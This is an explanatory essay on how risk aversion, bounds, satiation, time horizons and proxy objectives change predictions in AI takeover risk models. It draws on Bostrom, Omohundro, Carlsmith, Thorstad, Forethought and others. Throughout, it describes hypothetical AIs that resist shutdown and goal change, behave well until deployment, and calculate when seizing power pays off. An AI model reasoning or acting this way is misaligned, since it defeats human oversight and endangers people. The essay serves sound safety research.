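# How the Form of an AI's Utility Function Changes What AI Risk Models Predict

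## What is the form of a utility function, and why does a risk model depend on it?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, such that an agent prefers the option whose outcomes have the higher number on average. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to study choice under uncertainty. AI safety researchers use them to reason about what advanced AI systems might do, especially misaligned ones, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. A risk model is an argument or calculation that predicts harms and their likelihood from assumptions about AI systems. A risk model for misaligned AI needs an assumption about the AI's goals.

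Part of that assumption concerns content, such as whether the AI values paperclips or scientific knowledge. The rest concerns form. Two AIs could value only paperclips and rank every outcome the same way, yet act differently when they see a chance of takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power from humans without their agreement. One might attempt it at poor odds while the other might prefer a small, dependable supply of paperclips, because their utility functions grow at different rates as the number of paperclips increases.

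### One gamble, two functions

The expected utility of an option is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the research organisation Forethought proposes training AIs to prefer smaller, safer gains. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can have $40 for certain, or toss a coin for $100 or nothing.

If utility equals the number of dollars, the certain $40 has a utility of 40 and the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so the agent tosses the coin. If utility is instead the square root of the number of dollars, the certain $40 has a utility of about 6.3 and the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent takes the $40.

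Both agents rank $100 above $40 and $40 above nothing. If the $100 were certain, both would take it, and so would any agent whose utility rises with money. When outcomes are certain, an agent picks the one with the highest utility, and taking the square root of every utility doesn't change which is highest. Only the order matters, so the curve's shape has no effect. When chance is involved, the size of the gaps between utilities matters too. The coin toss is worth taking only if $100 is more than twice as good as $40, relative to getting nothing.

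This doesn't depend on money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If being dry without an umbrella has a utility of 10, being dry with one 5, and being wet 0, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 compared with 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

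Some changes to the numbers make no difference even under uncertainty. An agent's choices stay the same if someone multiplies all its utilities by a positive constant or adds a constant to them, much as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the weather alone. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 where such numbers come from. As a companion entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), sets out, their theorem needs four conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles:

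- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: for any gamble ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good.
- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into both options, in the same proportion, never changes which one it prefers.

An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, and that function is unique apart from its scale and zero point. A single utility value, such as 7, therefore means nothing by itself, but the ratio between two differences in utility is meaningful, and the calculations about takeover depend on such a ratio.

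### Features of form

Many risk models simplify by making utility depend only on resources such as money, computing power, energy and matter. The introductory essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* defines the utility of a quantity of resources as how good an outcome the agent could attain with it, so an AI can have a utility function over resources without caring about them for their own sake. If the function is a straight line, the AI is risk-neutral in resources and values a gamble at its average payoff. If it bends downwards (a concave function), each further unit adds less utility, and the AI is risk-averse in resources. If it bends upwards (a convex function), the AI will give up a guaranteed amount for a gamble with the same average payoff.

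Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that additional money is worth less to someone the more they already have. He wrote that paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000 could be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper. Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, argues that very different AI goals lead to risk aversion over resources, with a narrow class of exceptions.

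A function may also have a ceiling, a number that utility cannot exceed however large the resources grow.

Then there is reach in time. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a reward r at every time step while humans may shut it down for good. It can instead take over, at a one-off cost C, and be safe from shutdown ever after. The AI discounts the future: a reward one step later counts only γ times as much, where γ is below 1. With a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperating for ever is worth r/(1 − 0.99γ), and taking over at once is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C. Set γ at 0.99 and the comparison is about 50r against 99r − C, so the AI takes over unless the cost is very high. Set γ at 0.9 and it is about 9.2r against 9r − C. The AI now cooperates even if takeover costs nothing, because the step it spends on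 takeover earns no reward and the distant future counts for too little to make up the loss. The reward per step is the same in both cases. (Takeover always succeeds in this model, which favours attempting it.)

How much of space a utility function covers has a similar effect. An AI that cares only about the output of one factory has little use for other galaxies, except perhaps to protect the factory.

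In Saklakov's model, C is effectively infinite for an aligned AI. The misaligned AI's reward contains no penalty for harming or disempowering people, so its C covers only practical losses, such as damage in the conflict. Most objectives also leave a great deal out, and a change to the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalises is called a side effect.

Strictly speaking, the last feature is a rule for using the function. A maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set standard. If utility equals dollars and the standard is 30, a satisficer could accept either the certain $40 or the coin toss, and we can't predict which from the standard alone.

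### Bounded, satiable, risk-averse

"Bounded", "satiable" and "risk-averse" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A bounded utility function has a ceiling. An agent is satiable in resources if a limited amount fully or almost fully meets its preferences. Risk aversion concerns how the agent compares gambles with sure things. The table compares a linear utility function with three others, where x is the quantity of resources. Its last two columns give the certain amount the agent would find as good as a coin toss between a prize and nothing.

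| Utility function | u(10) | u(100) | Worth of a coin toss for 100 | Worth of a coin toss for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 100 | 50 | 500,000 |
| √x | 3.16 | 10 | 25 | 250,000 |
| 1 − 1/(1+x) | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.98 | about 1 |
| min(x, 10) | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The square root is risk-averse but unbounded. Its agent would accept half the average payoff to avoid the coin toss, and the amount it would accept grows without limit as the prize grows. The function 1 − 1/(1+x) keeps rising toward 1 but never reaches it. Its agent would always take one more unit if it were free and certain, but would risk almost nothing to get it. The function min(x, 10) equals x up to 10 and stays at 10 after that, so its agent is fully satiated at 10 and has no use for more. Below 10 the agent is risk-neutral, and would give up a certain 4 for a coin toss that pays 10 or nothing.

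How a bounded utility function affects an AI's behaviour depends on how many resources the AI needs to get near the bound. Suppose the function is 1 − 1/(1 + x/K), where x is the AI's resources and K is the resources of a whole galaxy. An AI that owned a galaxy would be only halfway to the upper bound. Over any amount that humans could plausibly offer, the curve is almost a straight line, so the AI is risk-neutral for practical purposes.

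A ceiling on utility does not guarantee risk aversion. Suppose an agent's utility is 0 below ten units and 1 at ten or more. If it had five units, it would stake them all on a 1% chance of ten, because five units are worth nothing to it. Conversely, *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) points out that a concave utility function, which makes an agent risk-averse, need not have a ceiling, though one that flattens quickly enough will.

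### Cooperate or take over

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the likelihood of AI aggression depends on how the AI's expected utility from cooperating compares with what it expects from successful and from failed aggression. Forethought gives the comparison a simple form. A misaligned AI can cooperate, in which case it receives a payment x with probability q and otherwise nothing. Or it can attempt takeover, in which case it gains a very large quantity of resources W with probability p and otherwise ends up with nothing. It prefers to cooperate when

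$$q\,u(x) + (1-q)\,u(0) > p\,u(W) + (1-p)\,u(0).$$

Both probabilities are the AI's own estimates. An AI that overrates its chances may attempt a takeover that fails, and one that distrusts human promises may turn down a sincere offer.

Subtracting u(0) from both sides and dividing gives a version that is easier to read (for p above zero and a payment the AI values at all):

$$\frac{q}{p} > \frac{u(W)-u(0)}{u(x)-u(0)}.$$

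The left side is the probability of payment divided by the probability of victory. The right side is the utility gain from total control divided by the utility gain from the payment, both measured from having nothing. Only the right side depends on the utility function, and it stays the same if the function's scale or zero point changes. If more resources are never worse, the right side is at least 1 for any payment smaller than W, so the AI cooperates only if it thinks payment is likelier than victory. How much likelier payment must be depends on the shape of the utility function. Forethought recommends aiming for u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), called constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), because it can bring the right side close to 1 with a small payment.

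The other features of the utility function's form change the values in the fraction. A short time horizon lowers u(W) if most of the gains from takeover come late. Some concern for people also lowers u(W) if takeover would hurt them.

### Tiny probabilities and the case for a ceiling

Some theorists hold that a rational agent's utility must be bounded, whatever the agent values. Their main worry is that otherwise very small chances of very large payoffs would dominate its decisions. Beckstead and Thomas describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good trade. But after 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

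An agent that maximises expected utility, with no ceiling on the utility of years, will accept a deal of this sort however small the chance. Suppose getting nothing has zero utility. Because utility has no ceiling, for any sure payoff and any probability p above zero, some finite prize has more than 1/p times the payoff's utility. A chance p of that prize then has higher expected utility than the sure payoff. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness. Under expected utility theory, the only way to avoid it is a ceiling, which leads to what they call timidity, where at some point the agent refuses even a slight drop in probability, however much the prize increases.

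If utility has no upper bound, risk aversion only partly protects against infinite expected utility, as the St Petersburg gamble shows. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2^n if that happens on toss n. The average payoff is infinite, but an agent with square-root utility would pay only about $5.83 to play. If the prizes are raised to $4^n, however, that agent's expected utility is infinite.

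There are also formal arguments for bounded utility. According to *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019), Kenneth Arrow proved in 1970 that his conditions for expected utility force the function to be bounded above and below. The philosopher Vann McGee constructed an infinite series of bets, each favourable by itself, that together guarantee a loss to an agent with unbounded utility. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay in favour of bounded utility, relies on McGee's proof but concedes that nobody has time to make infinitely many bets. One commenter compared the proof to regrouping the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 …, which can seem to reach plus or minus infinity depending on where the brackets go, though this doesn't imply that there is a largest whole number.

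Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, considers it premature to resort to bounded utility. He uses the hyperreals, a number system with many different infinite values, to compare gambles whose averages are infinite. He also objects that a ceiling on utility distorts ordinary cases, because someone with bounded utility can't hold that one more happy life is equally good however many others exist. Ord's method solves the problem of infinite averages but doesn't prevent recklessness, since the devil's offers are all finite.

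This dispute has limited bearing on the choice between cooperation and takeover, because W is huge but finite. The choice depends on how u(W) compares with u(x), and a function whose upper bound is far above u(W) gives nearly the same answer as one with no upper bound. The arguments are also about how a rational agent should value things, and training need not produce an agent that values things that way.

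It need not produce an agent with a literal utility function, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that even for people, some theorists take utility to be a real quantity, such as strength of desire, while others treat it as a convenient way to represent preferences. A risk model needs only the second, weaker reading, in which u summarises how an AI trades chances against amounts. Forethought accepts that real AIs can at best approximate such a function and that their preferences may be "messy, context dependent", but expects deals to work even with very loose approximations. However, a function inferred from an AI's choices about small gambles may not predict its choices about large ones. One of Forethought's examples is an AI that is nearly risk-neutral when $1,000 is at stake and very risk-averse when many millions are. Nobody can observe how an AI chooses at the scale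 of W until it faces a real choice of that size.

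## What does the paperclip maximiser show, and which of its assumptions do the work?

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI that destroys humanity in order to make as many paperclips as possible, though it has no hostility towards people. Its utility function is linear, with utility equal to the number of paperclips. Many later arguments about misaligned AI start from this example or a similar one.

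### Where the example came from

Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) uses paperclips in two examples about superintelligence, which it defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The first example illustrates the claim that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to alter that goal. In the second, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing an AI's goal system, and the AI turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

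An AI that judges every option by its present goal will generally have no reason to change that goal, which makes the paperclip maximiser dangerous. Bostrom still recommended giving an AI a single overriding goal, friendliness to people, because the same stability would keep it friendly.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) asked what sufficiently advanced AIs would have in common whatever their goals. He called these common features drives, "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a conference talk, later published as a transcript (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro 2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it will try to prevent that. It would play less chess if its goal were changed, so it will also protect its goal. Space, time, energy and matter all help it play,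 and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

Omohundro also argued that self-improving AIs would come to have utility functions even if nobody gave them one. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles and burn fuel without ending up better off by its own standards, and others can exploit it. An AI that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove such inconsistencies, and the limit of that process is an agent that maximises expected utility. Even if this is right, it doesn't determine the shape of the function, because an agent whose utility has a ceiling can be just as consistent as the paperclip maximiser.

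*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the argument its standard form as two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something the agent values for its own sake. If this is true, we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent AI to see that paperclips are pointless. The thesis only concerns what is possible, and Bostrom noted that it doesn't make any particular goal easy to instil. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means, such as survival and resources, help to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This thesis, which other researchers have since tried to prove formally, predicts what an agent will find useful, but not how much it will want or what it will risk to get it.

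### From paperclips to extinction

The reasoning has six steps. The assumption behind each one is in brackets.

1. The AI judges every option only by the number of paperclips it leads to (one goal).
2. It never has enough. However many paperclips exist, more would be better, so it always has a use for more matter and energy (no ceiling).
3. It will run large risks for large gains. The billionth tonne of steel makes as many paperclips as the first, so a small chance of a vast quantity can outweigh the certainty of a modest one (steady returns to resources).
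4. It plans for the distant future. A paperclip made in a billion years counts as much as one made today, so the AI protects itself and its goal, and prepares to expand into space (no end date).
5. It has reasons to remove people and none to spare them. They might switch it off, and their bodies and farmland contain usable matter (no weight on people).
6. It tries to take control of the world and succeeds (enough capability to win).

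The previous section's comparison of cooperation and takeover shows how extreme the third step is. Suppose people could guarantee the AI all the resources of one star, while a successful takeover would give it a galaxy of 100 billion stars and a failed one would leave it with nothing. If paperclips are proportional to resources, the galaxy is worth 100 billion times as much to the AI as the star. The AI therefore attempts a takeover whenever it puts its chance of success above one in 100 billion.

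### Removing the assumptions

If the AI wants staples as well as paperclips, the argument still works. A second goal weakens it only if that goal gives the AI a reason not to harm people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. So the first assumption, that the AI has only one goal, matters mainly because it guarantees the fifth, that nothing the AI values counts against harming people.

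Without the fifth assumption, the AI gives people some weight, and the outcome depends on how much. Suppose it values humanity's survival as highly as 10^20 paperclips. The Earth contains enough iron for about 2 × 10^27 one-gram paperclips, so if sparing people meant leaving the planet intact, the AI would not spare them. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping", in which the agent values another goal so strongly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the disvalue of disempowering humanity. He doubts that developers would deploy agents so badly misaligned. Whether swamping can happen also depends on the form of the utility function. If the utility of paperclips levelled off below the value the AI places on humanity's survival, no number of paperclips could outweigh it.

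Suppose next that the AI gains no utility from paperclips beyond the first million. The second step then fails, because the AI has no direct use for more steel once it has made that many. Bostrom argued, however, that an AI with a limited target might keep acquiring resources to check that it had met the target. The second step still holds if utility keeps rising towards a limit without ever reaching it.

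Such a curve does weaken the third step. In the example with the stars, an AI with square-root utility would need a chance of success above about one in 316,000 before it attempted a takeover. With the function 1 − 1/(1 + x), where x is the number of stars, it would need better than even odds. But if success were certain, all three AIs would take over. Bostrom makes a similar point about space. An AI could start colonising much of the observable universe by building a single self-reproducing probe, so expansion could be worthwhile even if the AI gained little from the extra resources. The curve therefore matters most when the AI might lose.

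An end date weakens the fourth step. An AI that counts only the paperclips made before Friday has no reason to survive after that or to send probes to other stars. It could still be dangerous until then. Carlsmith (2021) warns in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that an extremely capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time.

Discounting the future restrains an AI less reliably than an end date does. In Saklakov's model, steep discounting made the AI cooperate because takeover meant giving up reward now for safety later. Bostrom considers an AI that has already won and is deciding whether to keep expanding. Discounting wouldn't make it stop, because the resources used to launch a probe 100 million years from now would be discounted by the same factor as the resources the probe would collect. So discounting restrains an AI only when the losses come well before the gains.

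Limiting the AI's concern to one region of space would not be enough either. Bostrom argues that an AI that cared only about its home planet could still use the rest of the cosmos to build computers to plan the best use of the planet and defences to protect it.

Without the sixth assumption, the same utility function can produce ordinary good behaviour. A paperclip maximiser that couldn't defeat humanity might get the most paperclips by taking a job and spending its wages on them. Bostrom describes an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi and cooperates as long as cooperation yields the most digits. It stops cooperating once it expects to calculate more digits by destroying the human species. A weak AI's cooperation is therefore poor evidence about what it would do with more power.

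Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give unless we know something about its goals. More money and more scientific knowledge, for instance, would help with different things. He also finds that the prediction from instrumental convergence that an agent will seek power is more informative when the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, as the sixth step assumes.

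### A cure for cancer

A worthwhile goal is not necessarily safer than making paperclips. In a 2019 example that Thorstad quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of the disease every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living human, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds.

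Unlike the paperclip maximiser, this AI has a goal with a natural end, the discovery of a cure. It has no use for other galaxies and no interest in the distant future. If its utility is simply minus the number of days until the cure, its utility can't exceed zero. The story still assumes that the AI gives no weight to what it does to people, is too powerful for anyone to stop, and maximises its utility. Many research programmes would eventually find a cure, most of them without giving everyone cancer, but a maximiser must choose the fastest. The AI's short time horizon offers no protection, because its hurry causes the harm. However, it needs living patients for its trials, so its plan doesn't include extinction.

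Thorstad objects that such examples rely on a crude picture of how an AI gets its goals. Rewards could easily go dramatically wrong if developers had to write them as simple instructions, but he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would understand human requests so poorly. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused, explaining that its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm. Thorstad accepts that training produces some misaligned goals. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But that was a very simple system, and he argues that no known case comes close to the misalignment a catastrophe would require.

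In 2003, Bostrom suggested that people wouldn't always need to define a goal in detail, because they could have the superintelligence work out what they meant. He still thought the choice of its top goal was of the utmost importance. For this approach to work, the AI must also have the goal of acting on the intentions it works out.

Carlsmith develops this into a direct reply to objections like Thorstad's. He argues that advanced AIs will probably understand what we want, because that is part of being capable, and that the difficulty is making them pursue it for its own sake. Suppose developers train AIs to obtain bananas in an environment where success depends on understanding people. The AIs might learn exactly what people mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever that earned them bananas, while still caring only about bananas. Similarly, humans now understand that natural selection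 favoured passing on genes, but they use contraception anyway.

GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that language models understand the request better than Russell's imaginary system does. It is weaker evidence about motives, because an AI that understood the question but wanted something else would have reason to give the same answer. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us. But the banana example shows only how an AI could understand what people want without being motivated to do it. Carlsmith calls it an open empirical question how often training will produce AIs with the wrong objectives.

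### Carlsmith's argument without utility maximisation

Carlsmith wrote his report partly to restate the case for concern without relying on models of utility maximisation. It has six premises about what will happen by 2070, each of which takes the earlier ones as given:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve.
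2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would seek it but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, of more than a trillion dollars in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
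6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

He put the overall probability at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

Carlsmith replaces the utility maximiser with a planner, a system that uses a model of the world to choose actions that score well by its criteria. He doesn't assume that its objectives are simple, constant or long-term, or that it is useful to describe it as maximising expected utility. The planner must also have what he calls strategic awareness, an understanding of how power over people and the world would affect its plans.

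That requirement deals with an objection to Omohundro's chess robot. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches, so no amount of computing power would lead it to pursue that goal in the outside world. Carlsmith's definitions imply the same about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which plans but models only the board, whereas his argument concerns systems that model much more.

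Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on an AI wanting unlimited resources either. He describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, a goal they could fully achieve, yet they learned to take the ramps and lock them away. The hiders had no direct use for the ramps, but the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defences. The environment was very simple, and Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning was involved.

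One of the remaining assumptions about form is that the AI has long-term objectives. Carlsmith considers such AIs the clearest danger, because they have time to gain and use power, and can make temporary sacrifices such as behaving well until deployment. He expects short-term objectives to make AIs safer, but thinks people will want AIs for long-term work such as running companies.

Another assumption is that gaining more power remains worth the effort. Carlsmith observes that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, though most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Their choice depends on how much they value the money and how hard it is to get. He lists objectives that "benefit less from marginal resources" among possible ways to make AIs seek power in fewer situations, so his argument is weaker for an AI that is risk-averse in resources.

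Showing that power is generally useful is not enough to support Carlsmith's fifth premise. Thorstad argues that the usual arguments support only the claim that many agents would pursue some power, not the much stronger claim that they would pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, many people want a salary, but very few want to rule the world. Carlsmith's premise allows many systems to disempower humanity together, so no single AI has to want total power, but the amount they seek between them must still be very large.

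The last assumption is that the AI's objectives don't count heavily against seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, plans to supply only one. If plans that involved seizing power scored very low by its criteria, it would leave one town without electricity but wouldn't try to seize power.

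## What happens to the things an objective leaves out?

In Carlsmith's example, an AI runs an electricity grid, and its objective counts only the power supplied to the first of two towns. If there is too little power for both, each unit that reaches the second town is a unit the first can't use. The AI therefore leaves the second town in the dark as a side effect of pursuing its objective, and need not have anything against that town. Such side effects can be trivial, but they become dangerous when the neglected thing uses resources that the AI could put towards its goal.

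### One resource, two goods

Suppose people value two goods, and the total value they get from amounts a and b is ln a + ln b. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as a quantity grows and falls without limit as the quantity approaches zero, so a unit of either good matters most when there is little of it. Both goods draw on the same resource, which limits a + b to 10. Separately, b can't fall below 0.01. At the start there are 4 units of each good, and 2 units of the resource are unused. The best outcome would be 5 units of each, with a total value of 3.22. People then tell an AI to maximise a.

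| a | b | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Raising a to 6 uses only the idle resource, so people gain. After that, every additional unit of a comes out of b. By the time a reaches 8, people have lost everything they had gained. They lose more than four times as much when a rises from 9 to 9.99 as when it rises from 6 to 9.

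An AI that hated b would also choose b = 0.01. It would behave differently from the indifferent AI only if the goods didn't share a resource, in which case the indifferent AI would leave b at 4 and the hostile one would still destroy it.

Nothing in this example is uncertain, so the curve of the AI's utility function makes no difference as long as utility keeps rising with a. The AI still ends at a = 9.99 if its utility is √a, or if it is 1 − 1/(1 + a), which has a ceiling of 1. An AI with utility min(a, 6) would have no reason to go beyond a = 6. A utility function that stops rising once the AI has enough resources can therefore protect b, but risk aversion or a ceiling alone does not.

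The result depends heavily on the curvature of people's utility function. If they valued a + b, the extra units of a would fully make up for the lost units of b, and the AI would raise the total from 8 to 10. The result also depends on the minimum level of b. With the original utility function, if b could fall to one millionth, the final value would be about −11.5.

### Regions an AI doesn't care about

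In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) apply similar reasoning to a whole universe, partly in reply to the suggestion that a powerful AI would leave people alone because resources are so plentiful.

In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region. Many actions need resources, which can include energy, matter and technology, and some actions produce new resources. The agent gives each region's final state a utility, adds up the utilities, and follows the plan with the highest total. If a region's state doesn't affect the total, the agent is indifferent to that region. We can imagine people living there.

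A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that yields new resources and pays back whatever it borrowed, as solar panels eventually repay the energy it took to make them. The central theorem has three conditions:

- The region offers a cheap lunch.
- The agent can spare the resources to start it.
- The proceeds would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them.

If all three hold, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region, because the agent can spend them elsewhere without giving up anything it values. A further theorem shows that an agent that cares slightly about the region still takes the resources if it gains more elsewhere than it could lose from any change to the region.

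Strictly, this proves only that the agent takes something from the region, not that it takes everything. To show how an agent could take nearly everything, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use an example called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a string of m bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which makes the bit permanently unusable, or use one unit to flip a bit. It tries to maximize the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose it gives the people's region no weight, and the other regions start with at least m zeros in total. Every optimal plan then burns all the bits in the people's region, or all but one, because the energy from each burned bit can turn a 0 into a 1 in another region.

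If the region has a positive weight, the agent still changes it by setting the bits there to 1 or burning them, leaving at most one 0. This doesn't help people who liked the original pattern.

The argument that resources are plentiful is also incomplete, because in the model an agent that can always use more energy still has a use for Earth's, however much there is in the asteroid belt. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land receives roughly 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10^8 joules of chemical energy in its plants and animals. Anyone who expects the agent to leave this energy alone must argue that collecting it would use more resources than it yields. Trade offers people limited protection, because the agent trades with them only as long as it gets more that way than by force.

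All this follows for the agent they describe, which knows the result of every plan. If people could fight back effectively, taking their resources might use up more than it gained, and there would be no "cheap lunch". If the result of a fight were uncertain, a risk-averse agent might trade where a risk-neutral one would attack, but a model without chance can't represent that difference. The third condition also fails for an agent that is already fully satisfied. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* lists this work among attempts to formalise the idea that artificial agents are likely to seek power. The work proves something narrower, because its result applies only to regions whose resources are useful and easy to take.

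### When an incomplete objective must do harm

Maximising *a* alone harmed people who valued ln *a* + ln *b*, but would have benefited people who valued *a* + *b*. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives the general condition that determines which of these outcomes occurs.

In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but the attributes compete under a shared constraint. The designer gives the AI a proxy for what people want that includes only some of these attributes. The AI then changes the world step by step to increase the proxy's value, as far as the constraint allows.

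If the AI settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. Otherwise the AI could lower one of them further and use what that frees up to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This isn't always bad, since the minimum might be tolerable or the gains might make up for it.

The main theorem identifies when the outcome must be bad, in the sense that for any level of utility, however low, the AI will end up at or below it if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true of every incomplete proxy exactly when, for each level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set, which here means that they don't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. People who value ln a + ln b meet this condition, but people who value a + b don't, because if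 b had no minimum, a could rise forever while b fell by the same amount, leaving their utility unchanged.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility people gain from a small increase in it, divided by the room that increase takes up. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. In the example, the sensitivity of a is 1/a.

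The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. People value the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, so each attribute gets steadily harder to increase. The designers put revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, total value rises at first, levels off, and then falls. The same happens if the proxy contains any other pair of attributes.

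The theorem applies to any continuous proxy that always rises with the attributes it mentions, including bounded and risk-averse proxies. It doesn't apply to a proxy that stops rising at some point, such as min(a, 6).

The theorem's least realistic assumption is that attributes only compete. In practice, an AI may need some of the things its objective omits. Russell's cancer-curing AI needed living patients, and a factory may need healthy workers until machines can replace them. The theorem also describes the end point of optimisation, and an AI that stopped earlier because it could only raise a to 7 would leave people better off than at the start.

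Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The simpler one is for the AI to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on its proxy is a real gain. In the example, b would stay at 4 and a would stop at 6, giving a value of 3.18, just short of the best possible. But it is hard to get an AI to hold constant a large number of things that nobody has listed.

Alternatively, people can revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the AI off. This alone doesn't help in the worst case, because the AI might destroy a huge amount of an omitted good for a tiny gain before anyone could react. The only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. But if the AI never wastes resources, people can name the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, let it make small improvements, and choose again. For example, with a at 6 and b at 4, they would tell it to raise b and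 stop it when both reached 5.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. But the AI must work slowly enough for people to keep up, and it must let them change its objective. Omohundro's chess robot would not meet the second requirement because it protects its goal.

### How much an objective has to specify

An objective can include everything people care about and still assign the wrong value to some outcomes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information an objective must contain before a very capable AI can safely pursue it.

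The paper's theorems cover outcome-based objectives, which it calls consequentialist. The reward depends only on what happens, not on how the AI brings it about. Such objectives are attractive because people can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. The theorems do not cover objectives that score actions directly, as when developers train an AI to imitate people.

The designer's true reward gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The AI knows its environment, but it picks the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected reward under a proxy that the designer fixed in advance. The mutual information between the proxy and the true reward measures, in bits, how much someone could learn about the true reward from the proxy. If the designer builds the proxy from a message of fixed length, the message must be at least that many bits long.

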